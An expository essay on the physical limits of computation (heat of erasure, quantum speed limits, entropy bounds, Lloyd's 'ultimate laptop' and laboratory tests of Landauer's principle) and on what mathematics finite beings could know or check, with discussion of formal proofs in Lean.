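# Physical limits on computation and what mathematics can be known or checked inside the universe

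## What it means for mathematics to be within physical reach

The laws of physics limit how much information a region of space can hold and how many elementary logical steps a given amount of matter can carry out. These physical limits on computation apply to brains as well as computers, since both must store symbols in something physical and spend energy changing them. Mathematics has no such limits, and includes whole numbers with more digits than the observable universe has atoms and theorems whose shortest proofs from the usual axioms would be longer still. In *How Much Math Is Knowable?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025) asks which mathematical truths finite beings could ever know, given limited time and space and the laws of physics.

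One way to judge whether a piece of mathematics is within physical reach is to compare the bits and operations it requires with the number that physics allows. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, and an operation is one elementary logical step. Writing down a number takes a certain number of bits, and checking a proof takes a certain number of operations. Philosophers disagree about what follows when the requirement exceeds the physical limit. Most mathematicians would say that a number exists even if writing it down would take too many bits. Ultrafinitists hold that very large finite numbers do not exist, or have no determinate properties.

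### One number and four tasks

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses the number N = 2^(2^1000) as an example. N is written in binary as a 1 followed by 2^1000 (roughly 10^301) zeros, and has about 3 × 10^300 digits in decimal.

Nobody will ever write N out in full. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms, so writing one decimal digit on every atom would record less than one part in 10^220 of N's digits.

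The expression "2^(2^1000)" names N in a few symbols, and Aaronson plainly thinks that having too many digits to list does not make N an unknown power of two. But not every description that identifies a number makes it known. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also identifies exactly one number, and a program that tried candidates in turn would be sure to find it, yet no one would have called it a known prime. Aaronson explains the difference by how efficiently the digits can be computed. A known method prints the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, while nobody had a comparably efficient method that provably finds the next prime. By that standard N is known, although printing its digits would never finish.

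Proving a statement about N can be as easy as naming N. N is even, because it equals 2 × 2^(2^1000 − 1). Its last decimal digit is 6, because every power of two whose exponent is a positive multiple of 4 ends in 6 (16, 256, 4096 and so on), and 2^1000 is a multiple of 4. Both proofs fit on a line, and making N vastly bigger would not lengthen them.

The remaining task is to decide every statement of a given kind, such as every statement of the form "the kth decimal digit of N is d." A trick gave the last digit, and logarithms give the first few, but neither method gives the digits near the middle. Deciding all these statements correctly would amount to writing out N. So a person can easily decide some of them without being able to decide them all. Arguments about physical limits often go wrong by showing that one of these tasks is impossible and then drawing a conclusion about another.

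A few magnitudes are useful to keep at hand.

| Magnitude | What it roughly measures |
|---|---|
| 10^80 | Atoms in the observable universe |
| 10^120 | The cosmic budget, in round figures |
| 10^301 | Binary digits of N |
| 2^(10^120) | Different strings that 10^120 bits can form |

The cosmic budget is the estimated total of bits and operations available in the observable universe. Estimates vary with their assumptions. Aaronson quotes about 10^122 bits for any observable process, assuming the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The differences between estimates hardly matter for N, since 10^301 is 10^179 times 10^122.

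The jump from 10^120 to 2^(10^120) is of a different order. The 121 decimal digits of 10^120 fit on two lines of paper, though counting up to it one step at a time would use about all the available operations. Writing 2^(10^120) in binary would use about all the available bits, and N is even larger.

### Journal proofs and formal derivations

A proof must have a definite length before one can ask whether it fits inside the universe. Proofs in mathematics journals do not quite have one, because they mix prose with symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. Referees do not fill in all of those steps either. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) cites interviews with journal editors who judge importance first and treat checking correctness as slow and never a guarantee.

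A formal derivation is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any list of formulas is a derivation. Programs that do this are called proof checkers, and the most prominent now is Lean.

The axioms are starting points that are assumed without proof. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its symbols, listed in Barrow's *Gödel and Physics*, include 0, +, ×, = and S, which means "successor of", so 2 is written SS0. The axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y) govern addition. They imply that SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, or 2 + 2 = 4. Another group of axioms lets us conclude by induction that a statement is true of every number if it is true of 0, and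 true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n. In this notation the numeral for N is a 0 with N copies of S in front of it, which is far longer than in binary, and a derivation that N is even has to use a definition of powers.

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has a wider range than Peano arithmetic. Granville (2023), in *Accepted Proofs*, describes these axioms, the nine of Zermelo and Fraenkel plus the axiom of choice, as the essentially unchanged foundation of most pure mathematics for the last century. Almost every ordinary mathematical object, including the whole numbers, can be represented as a set in ZFC. ZFC also proves more about whole numbers than Peano arithmetic does. Granville's example is a theorem of Paris and Harrington in combinatorics, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove even though it is only slightly more complicated than results that specialists use daily. Lean's logic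 is stronger still. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, start from the known result that this logic is free of contradiction if and only if ZFC remains so when infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" are added, which are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist.

Most mathematicians assume that a correct journal proof could be turned into a formal derivation, though doing so takes considerable labour. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) compares two versions of one recent result in combinatorics, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The combinatorics paper has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, the units in which Lean code states definitions and lemmas. A larger case is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers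 satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, while the Lean proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), which the company's AI model Claude wrote, is 13 million lines long.

The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human-written proof is called the "de Bruijn factor". A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that it is very large in theoretical computer science. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the raw ratio overstates how much length formalization adds. Wiles's proof relied on many earlier published results, as Bailey (2026) points out in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, whereas a formal proof must include proofs of everything it depends on.

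A derivation can also exist before any readable proof does. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the primes, as Lean code. Within a day it had been certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Fukui notes that by then no one had written the argument out for human readers.

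A proof checker can verify a proof of a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement matches what mathematicians meant. In a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it quantifies over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any purported proof of it.

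A derivation of a theorem also does not make every argument for it valid. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a common garbled version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime, in which one multiplies together all the numbers up to a supposed largest prime N, adds 1, and concludes that the result is prime. If N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. That step is still wrong even though the theorem has valid derivations in Lean.

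Granville also worries that a reader might be convinced by each line of a formal proof and never grasp the whole. This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep writing journal proofs. But to compare proofs with the available physical resources, we should measure the formal derivation, because we can count its symbols.

### Limits that more time would not remove

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any mathematical statement was true or false. To examine that hope, Alan Turing needed a precise definition of "mechanical procedure", so he devised an imaginary machine. In the simple version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine*, a head scans one square at a time on an endless tape, and each square holds a 0 or a 1. At every step the machine erases the symbol it finds, prints a 0 or a 1,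 moves to an adjacent square and enters a new state, all according to a finite table of rules. As far as anyone knows, Turing machines can calculate anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time.

Some questions defeat every such machine. Suppose a machine H could take the description of any machine, with any input, and always answer correctly whether that machine eventually halts. One could then build a machine D that reads a description, uses H to find out whether the machine so described halts when its input is its own description, and does the opposite: D runs for ever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Now give D its own description. It halts exactly if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. (The Busy Beaver numbers, which record the most steps any n-state machine takes before halting on a blank tape, grow faster than any computable function for a closely related reason.)

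A version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which he proved in 1931 by another route, follows from the same argument. If a set of axioms proved only true statements about which machines halt, and settled every case, a machine could list all the derivations from those axioms, shortest first, until it reached the one that answered the question at hand. That machine would be H, which the argument rules out. Barrow gives the conditions of Gödel's own theorem. If a system is finitely specified, includes arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it is incomplete, meaning that some statement in its language has neither a proof nor a disproof. By Gödel's second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

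Gödel's and Turing's results hold even with unlimited time and memory, so a larger universe would not help. Physics imposes other limits, which apply even where theirs do not. Euclidean geometry is the clearest example. Alfred Tarski showed that it is complete and that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in it, as Hilbert had hoped for mathematics generally. But according to Barrow, the procedure can take up to exp(exp n) steps for a statement of n symbols, which, taken literally, exceeds 10^120 at n = 6.

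This estimate should not be taken literally, because formulas like this describe growth for long statements and are a poor guide to short ones. It is also only an upper bound on the work required, so a cleverer procedure might be faster. Showing that a problem is out of physical reach requires a proof that every procedure for solving it is slow.

### Counting steps and gates

Computer scientists usually ask how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size n. P is the class of problems that some procedure can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of problems whose solutions some procedure can check that quickly. For example, solving a Sudoku may take an afternoon, but checking the completed grid takes a moment. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly everyone in the field assumes that the two classes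 differ, but nobody has proved it.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a given statement has a derivation of at most n symbols. Unlike Hilbert's general problem, this one is decidable, since a computer could try every string up to that length. But the number of strings quickly becomes enormous. If the derivation may take 1,000 bits, about two lines of print, there are 2^1000 candidates. Checking any one of them is quick, so the problem belongs to NP. Aaronson argues that if P equals NP, a machine could find a proof of any theorem in a reasonable time, provided the theorem has a proof of reasonable length.

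A theorem would be out of physical reach if every proof of it were longer than the universe can hold. Granville asks whether some statement might be provable from the standard axioms, but only by proofs too long for humanity's timespan. He observes that even if every atom were a computer working until the end of time, the total number of steps would be finite.

P and NP are poorly suited to a question about one particular universe, because they describe how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger without limit, and they ignore constants. Aaronson concedes that a procedure taking n^10000 steps counts as efficient and one taking 1.00000001^n steps does not. At n = 2 the first already needs about 10^3010 steps, far more than the universe could perform, while at n = 1,000,000 the formula for the second gives barely more than 1. The distinction works much better in practice than these examples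 suggest, but a claim that some problem takes more than 10^120 operations still needs a count at a specific input size.

Boolean circuits make such counts possible. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two. For instance, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Adding two n-bit numbers takes about 5n gates. Each circuit handles inputs of one fixed length, so questions of 100 bits and questions of 101 bits need different circuits.

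For any fixed question length, some circuit correctly answers every yes-or-no question of a given kind, even for the halting problem, because there are finitely many questions and the circuit could contain a table of the answers. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for constructing these circuits, but it doesn't rule out their existence. Aaronson makes a similar point about a table that stores a reply to every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits. The table is finite and therefore computable, but much too large for the observable universe. Once the length of the questions is fixed, the remaining obstacle is size, which physics constrains because every gate in a working machine takes up room and needs energy to run at any given speed.

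## Limits on a single computer derived from physical law

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat a logic gate gives off, quantum mechanics limits how fast the gate can change state with a given amount of energy, and gravity appears to limit how many bits fit into a given space. Only the quantum limit is a theorem, and physicists disagree about what it implies for computers.

### The heat released by erasing a bit

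In 1949 von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release about kT of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Rolf Landauer corrected this in the early 1960s by showing that only irreversible operations, whose inputs cannot be recovered from their outputs, have to release heat (Reilly and Lloyd, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, 2025).

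The argument, as explained in Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), starts from the fact that the basic laws of physics are one-to-one, meaning that two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, because the memory cell ends up at 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. The information about its earlier value must therefore survive somewhere else. If it survives in another bit of the computer, the machine has only moved it. Otherwise it goes into the microscopic motion of the surroundings, doubling their number of possible states.

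Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so doubling that number adds k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain this much entropy when they absorb kT ln 2 of heat, an amount called the Landauer limit. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The limit assumes that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the machine has no other record of its value. A machine with a second copy can use that copy to reset the first bit without releasing heat. Given these assumptions, the limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never decreases. Physicists have since tested the limit on single bits in the laboratory.

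At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures at room temperature. Present chips use far more energy per operation. In *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, Gurses (2026) uses a figure of 6.5 × 10^-16 joules for one switching event in a high-performance gate of 2023, which is more than 200,000 times the Landauer limit.

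A computer can also avoid the heat released by erasing bits if it erases none. An ordinary AND gate loses information, since three of its four possible inputs give the output 0. The Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It takes three bits X, Y and Z, leaves X and Y unchanged, and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, it ends as X AND Y. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. Toffoli gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit.

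Reversible gates accumulate intermediate bits, and erasing those bits at the end would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. In his method, the machine runs the computation forwards and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank bits, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns everything except the copied answer to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes a lot of memory. A machine can use less memory by clearing its records in stages, but that requires more steps.

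A proof checker's answer is a single bit, "valid" or "invalid", so the Landauer limit does not by itself restrict how long a derivation a machine could check with a given supply of energy.

Reversible machines would still give off some heat in practice. Gurses notes that reversible logic has no minimum heat per operation, and that its loss shrinks as the machine runs more slowly. *Autonomous Quantum Processing Unit* (2024) models a quantum computer together with the clock that times its gates. In this theoretical model, more accurate gates need a clock that dissipates more. Errors add further heat, which matters a great deal for the extreme machine described below.

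### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on the speed of computation in 1962. A mass m has energy mc², and quantum mechanics associates an energy E with a frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The frequency for a mass m is therefore mc²/h, which gives a limit of about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram.

Bremermann justified this with the uncertainty relation between energy and time, but the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes the justification's validity as largely disputed. Lloyd reports one complaint, that Bremermann misread the relation. It sets a minimum time for a system with a given spread of energies to change into a distinguishably different state, rather than a minimum time for measuring an energy to a given accuracy.

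That minimum is no use as a general speed limit, because a system with low average energy can still have an enormous energy spread. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (Margolus and Levitin, 1998) proved a bound that depends only on the average energy E, measured from the system's lowest possible energy. The proof is short enough to give here.

A quantum state is generally a superposition, or weighted combination, of states with definite energies E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, with weights p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. In time t, the part with energy Eₙ turns through an angle Eₙt/ħ, where ħ is h/2π. The system has reached a state "orthogonal" to its starting state, meaning that a measurement can distinguish the two with certainty, when the weighted averages of the cosines and of the sines of these angles are both 0.

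For every x of at least 0,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

We set x = Eₙt/ħ and take the weighted average over all the energies. The average of x is Et/ħ, and the cosine and sine terms both average to zero at the moment of interest. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t ≥ πħ/(2E).

A system can thus make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. This is the Margolus–Levitin bound. For one kilogram with all its mass counted as energy, E is 8.99 × 10^16 joules and the bound is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. The bound also applies to reversible operations, because its proof does not involve erasure. Splitting the energy among parallel gates does not raise the total rate, because each gate slows down in proportion.

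An equal superposition of the energies 0 and 2E reaches the bound exactly, but it only alternates between two states. For a long sequence of different states, Margolus and Levitin give half the rate, or 2.7 × 10^50 changes of state per second for a kilogram. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) classifies all the systems that attain the bound, which are a very restricted set.

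The bound is a theorem of quantum mechanics for isolated systems governed by unchanging laws, and it requires no assumptions about technology. Some small devices already reach it. Lloyd points out that quantum computers that store bits in nuclear spins flip them as fast as the interaction energy allows. These computers perform far fewer than 10^50 operations per second because nearly all of their energy is in the mass of the nuclei, where it does not contribute to the computation.

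### How much information fits in a region

A system with 2^m distinguishable states can store m bits, so the maximum number of bits a region can store is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. The known upper limits on that entropy come from black holes. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from within which nothing escapes, and is about 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre.

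If the second law of thermodynamics holds for black holes, the information in a region cannot exceed a limit proportional to its surface area, called the holographic area bound. Doubling the width of a memory multiplies this limit by four, although the volume grows by a factor of eight. To see why the bound holds, suppose a ball of ordinary matter held more entropy than a black hole of the same surface area. The ball would have to be lighter than the black hole, or it would already have collapsed. One could then add matter until it collapsed into a black hole of that area, which would have less entropy than the ball had at the start, violating the second law.

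The Bekenstein bound is much tighter for anything lighter than a black hole. It limits a region of radius R containing energy E to

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

In a rough version of the argument, a package of that size and energy falls into a black hole just wide enough for it to fit. By the formula for black-hole entropy, the hole's entropy rises by about 4πkRE/(ħc), while the package's entropy disappears from the outside world. The second law then requires that the package had no more entropy than the hole gained. Jacob Bekenstein's more careful argument replaces the 4π with 2π.

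A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. If it contains one kilogram, the Bekenstein bound limits it to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The area bound for the same sphere is about 7 × 10^67 bits, but reaching that would take a black hole with about seven times the mass of Earth. At that mass the two bounds agree. Adding more energy would raise the Bekenstein bound, but it would also make the black hole larger than the sphere, so the extra information would not be inside the original sphere.

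These bounds are less certain than the Margolus–Levitin theorem because they assume that the second law applies to black holes. Nobody has a complete theory of quantum gravity from which to derive that assumption. Physicists can prove versions of the Bekenstein bound for quantum fields without gravity if they define entropy carefully, but the area bound remains a well-motivated conjecture. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) interprets the Bekenstein bound in its abstract as the memory counterpart of a limit on speeding up computers by time dilation and similar effects.

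### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do at the limits of physics, and called this machine the "ultimate laptop". It would perform the 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second found above if it could turn all of its mass into usable energy and control that energy perfectly.

In a year, this computer would perform about 1.7 × 10^58 operations. If testing a candidate proof took only one operation, it could try every 193-bit string in that time. Searching all 1,000-bit derivations would still be infeasible.

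Lloyd estimated the memory from the state of highest entropy with this energy and volume, which he approximated as hot radiation. Counting only photons, the temperature is 5.87 × 10^8 K. The entropy of radiation is 4E/(3T), which gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle would raise the figure, but not by much, because entropy grows with the fourth root of the number of kinds, so ten thousand times as many kinds would multiply the memory by ten.

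This estimate is far below the 10^42 bits of the Bekenstein bound, and it better reflects what a kilogram in a litre could store. Lloyd compares the working memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He also considers a cooler machine made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each of about 10^25 nuclei, and estimates that it could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

The speed of light limits how the ultimate laptop can use its operations. Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross ten centimetres, while each bit flips about 10^19 times a second, so a bit can flip billions of times before a signal arrives from the far side. The machine would be good at jobs that divide into many independent parts and much worse at long chains of steps that each need data from all over the memory. Checking a formal derivation can mostly be divided into independent parts, since each line depends only on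 the earlier lines it cites and separate processors can check separate lines.

Errors are a more serious obstacle. To correct an error, a computer has to expel the information about what went wrong, and by Landauer's argument expelling each bit releases heat. Lloyd assumes that the laptop radiates this information from its surface at the temperature of its memory. The laptop would then overheat unless fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun, and would take in and radiate energy equal to its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

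Reversible computing does not eliminate the energy needed to correct errors. Reilly and Lloyd show that with an error probability ε per step, the number of fresh, known bits needed for correction grows at least in proportion to ε log(1/ε) times the number of steps. At one error in 10^10 operations, a run of 10^50 steps would consume more than 10^41 fresh bits, ten billion times the laptop's memory. The computer could store the record of its errors instead of expelling it, but then its memory would fill up. A reversible proof checker could therefore carry out its logical steps without dissipating energy, but if each step had some fixed chance of error, a long enough derivation would still exhaust any fixed supply of energy.

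Compressing the laptop into a black hole leaves its energy, and therefore its speed, unchanged. But its radius shrinks to 1.5 × 10^-27 metres and its memory to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five petabytes. This is far less than hot radiation in a litre can hold, because a black hole holds the most information for its size, though not for its mass, and a one-kilogram black hole is very small.

The black hole would be better at serial work, because a signal could travel round it in about the time a bit takes to flip. But it would evaporate through Hawking radiation in about 10^-19 seconds. Lloyd estimates that it could perform at most about 10^32 operations in that time.

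Nobody knows whether anyone could use such a computer, even in principle. Its output would have to come out in the Hawking radiation. Many physicists now expect information to escape this way, but decoding it might require an enormous computation. Reilly and Lloyd add that the black hole has too little room to store a record of its errors. Its error rate would have to be below roughly the square of the Planck mass (2.2 × 10^-8 kilograms) divided by the square of the black hole's mass, which for a one-kilogram black hole is about 5 × 10^-16 per operation. They consider the problem physically intractable.

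Gravity may also lower the speed limit. In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, Gambini, Porto and Pullin argue from gravitational limits on the accuracy of clocks that Lloyd's rate is about a thousand times too high for parallel computation and a billion times too high for serial computation. They estimate that the one-kilogram black hole could perform about 10^47 operations per second. These figures are more speculative than Lloyd's speed limit because they depend on how gravity affects quantum systems as well as on quantum mechanics.

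### Does every operation need a distinguishable state?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can move to a state distinguishable from its current one. This limits computation only if we assume that each operation is such a change. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, defend the assumption by arguing that only orthogonal states can be told apart without ambiguity. The assumption fits ordinary computers, whose registers hold definite bits after every step.

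It does not fit all quantum computers. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a machine that performs any number of gates, G, while passing through only about three mutually distinguishable states. Besides the qubits (quantum bits) that hold the data, the machine has a clock register that counts the gates. Moving the clock forward by one applies the corresponding gate to the data, and moving back by one undoes that gate. Mathematically, the clock behaves like a particle sliding along a line with one position for each gate.

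Jordan starts the particle as a wave spread over about G positions. Some of the computation would then already be done at the start, so he adds a long run of idle gates, which do nothing, before the real gates and another after them. The wave moves from the first idle run, through the real gates, to the second. Because it is so broad, it overlaps heavily with its position a moment earlier and passes through only a few distinct states in the whole journey. The timing of any single gate is very uncertain, but the clock keeps the gates in the right order. In a worked example with 2G idle gates at each end, a final measurement finds the computation complete with a probability of at least 88 per cent.

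A broad, slow wave has very little energy. As G increases, the energy falls as 1/G², while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G. The number of gates per second per joule therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit.

This refutes the claim that energy alone limits computing speed, though it doesn't provide a way to build an arbitrarily fast computer. In the version just described, the machine becomes slower as G grows. Making it faster at a fixed energy would require strengthening the interactions between its parts without limit. Jordan leaves open whether a cap on their strength would restore a speed limit, and whether such low-energy machines could tolerate noise. The simplest clock needs one qubit per gate, so limits on memory would cap the length of the run. More compact clocks exist, but they need more qubits to interact at once.

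Jordan himself doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed. He points out that a limit returns if qubits cannot be packed arbitrarily closely and signals cannot travel arbitrarily fast, since a gate acting on two qubits takes at least as long as a signal between them. If qubits are 10^-10 metres apart, about the size of an atom, light takes 3 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between them. A kilogram of matter with 10^25 such qubits could then perform no more than about 3 × 10^43 two-qubit gates per second, whatever its energy. Jordan warns that an attempt to derive a more fundamental packing limit from the area bound may fail where quantum gravity matters, because the idea of separate locations may become unclear there.

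In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) objects that Jordan's machine simulates a circuit and is not a complete algorithm, which might make the comparison unfair, and that it may not allow energy-efficient error correction. But he agrees that operations need not produce distinguishable states, and gives a simpler example. The task is to count the 1s in a long string of 0s and 1s, divide by 2n, and name one of the numbers 0 and n that is not the remainder. A single qubit can do this by rotating through an angle of π/n for every 1. Remainders of 0 and n leave it in opposite, distinguishable states, so one measurement at the end rules out one of them. Each rotation is only 1/n of a full flip, so it needs 1/n of the energy that a full flip would need in the same time.

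A similar gap appears in a standard quantum method for searching a list. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) notes that the adiabatic version, in which the system changes gradually from its initial state to the solution, reaches an orthogonal state only once. Quantum speed limits therefore put no strict bound on the energy of the search.

In *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, Michael Frank suggests instead that a system's energy might be exactly its rate of raw physical computing, given a suitable definition of the amount of computing. This may be a good way to measure physical change. But it would not measure how much useful computation a system can do, because Jordan's machine performs more and more gates with the same amount of energy.

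For a conventional proof checker, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram remains a valid ceiling. For a quantum machine that outputs only its final verdict, a ceiling requires assumptions about packing, signals, interaction strength or noise as well as energy.

Computers controlled in ordinary ways run well below the Margolus–Levitin rate. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, considered machines that pass through distinguishable states and found that their gate rate can grow at most in proportion to the power supplied. With control systems that behave classically, it grows only as the square root of the power. Woods also points out that a machine can reuse energy from one gate to the next, so the power needed for many gates is not simply the power for one gate multiplied by their number, a common inference from the speed limits.

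Restrepo Gaviria and Woods (2026), in *A Square-Root Barrier to Quantum Gate Speed under Linear Coupling*, proved a similar result for quantum gates driven by pulses of light or microwaves. If the pulse interacts with the qubit in the usual way and meets some conditions, the gate's speed grows no faster than the square root of the pulse's energy. Doubling the speed therefore takes at least four times the energy, even if the pulse is prepared in a special quantum state.

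## Laboratory tests of the physical limits

Physicists have tested the Landauer limit on single bits and the quantum speed limits on single atoms. At room temperature the Landauer limit is only about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so most experimenters do not measure the heat directly. They track a small moving object and calculate the heat from its path and the forces on it. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, point out that this method leaves out the vastly larger amount of energy used by the camera, lamps and computer.

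### Erasing one bit

A group in Lyon published the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it more fully. The group's memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched between two spots so rapidly that it created two wells with a barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the left, and then raised the barrier again. They followed the same steps whichever well the bead started in.

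Water molecules jostle the bead, so the heat varied from run to run. Some runs released less than the Landauer limit, and a few absorbed heat. The limit applies only to the average, which fell towards a fixed value as the erasure became slower. Bérut and colleagues fitted the average with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the duration of the erasure. They found a constant of 0.72 kT, compared with the Landauer limit of 0.693 kT. According to their fit, an erasure lasting 10 seconds releases about 1.5 kT, roughly twice the limit.

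The bead sometimes ended up in the wrong well, and the minimum heat is lower for an erasure that sometimes fails. Only about 80 per cent of the slowest runs, which lasted 40 seconds, succeeded. These runs released an average of 0.26 kT of heat, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.19 kT for that success rate. To compare their results with the full limit for erasure that always succeeds, Bérut and colleagues averaged over successful runs only, which is an approximation.

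Jun and colleagues avoided this problem by using a trap with no physical wells. A camera located a fluorescent particle, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert there, and electrodes applied that force, updated every 10 milliseconds. They could therefore make the barrier so high that the particle almost never crossed it by accident. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

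They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle could end up in either well, so this procedure erased nothing, and it took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. This comparison is the best evidence that the work in the erasure runs comes from erasing the bit and not from moving the particle.

*Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2016) used a memory closer to a real computer's. The bits were flat magnets less than 100 nanometres across that could each point in one of two directions. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the directions, and a second pushed every magnet into the state 1. A magnet's response lags behind the field, and the size of the lag gives the energy lost. The average loss over runs between 300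 and 400 K was 1.0 ± 0.22 kT. Five trials at room temperature gave 1.45 ± 0.35 kT, slightly more than two standard deviations above the limit. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the excess to magnets that were slightly misaligned with the field. IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* adds that these figures omit the energy needed to create the magnetic fields.

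*Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an experiment on the reverse process. At about 0.1 K, Koski and colleagues used one bit of information about an electron to extract nearly kT ln 2 of work from heat, which is close to the minimum work needed to erase a bit. If erasing the bit took less than kT ln 2, repeating the cycle could turn heat from a single source into unlimited work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

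### Faster erasure and quantum memories

The bead needs tens of seconds to approach the limit because water slows it down. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) reports erasures using a cantilever, a tiny springy beam that vibrates in air about 1,090 times a second. Electric forces gave it two resting positions. In slow erasures the work agreed with the Landauer limit to within 1 per cent. In simulations of the device, the work exceeded the limit by about 4.2 kT divided by the number of vibrations during the erasure. An erasure lasting 42 vibrations, or 39 milliseconds, would therefore take only 0.1 kT more work than the limit. By the Lyon group's fit, the bead would need about 80 seconds to get that close.

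This rule fails for erasures shorter than about two vibrations, because the cantilever doesn't have time to pass its heat to the air. It warms, as a gas does when compressed suddenly, and a simple procedure often leaves it in the wrong state. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on simulations to find better procedures. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the network's procedure cut the work to about a quarter. Its fast procedures failed in roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of attempts.

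A quantum memory's surroundings can be hardly bigger than the memory itself. In *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018), Yan, Xiong and colleagues stored a qubit in two internal states of a single calcium ion and used the ion's own vibration as the surroundings. A 33-microsecond laser pulse reset the qubit by transferring its entropy to the vibration. The heat released was clearly more than kT times the drop in the qubit's entropy (measured in units of k), and the gap widened at lower temperatures.

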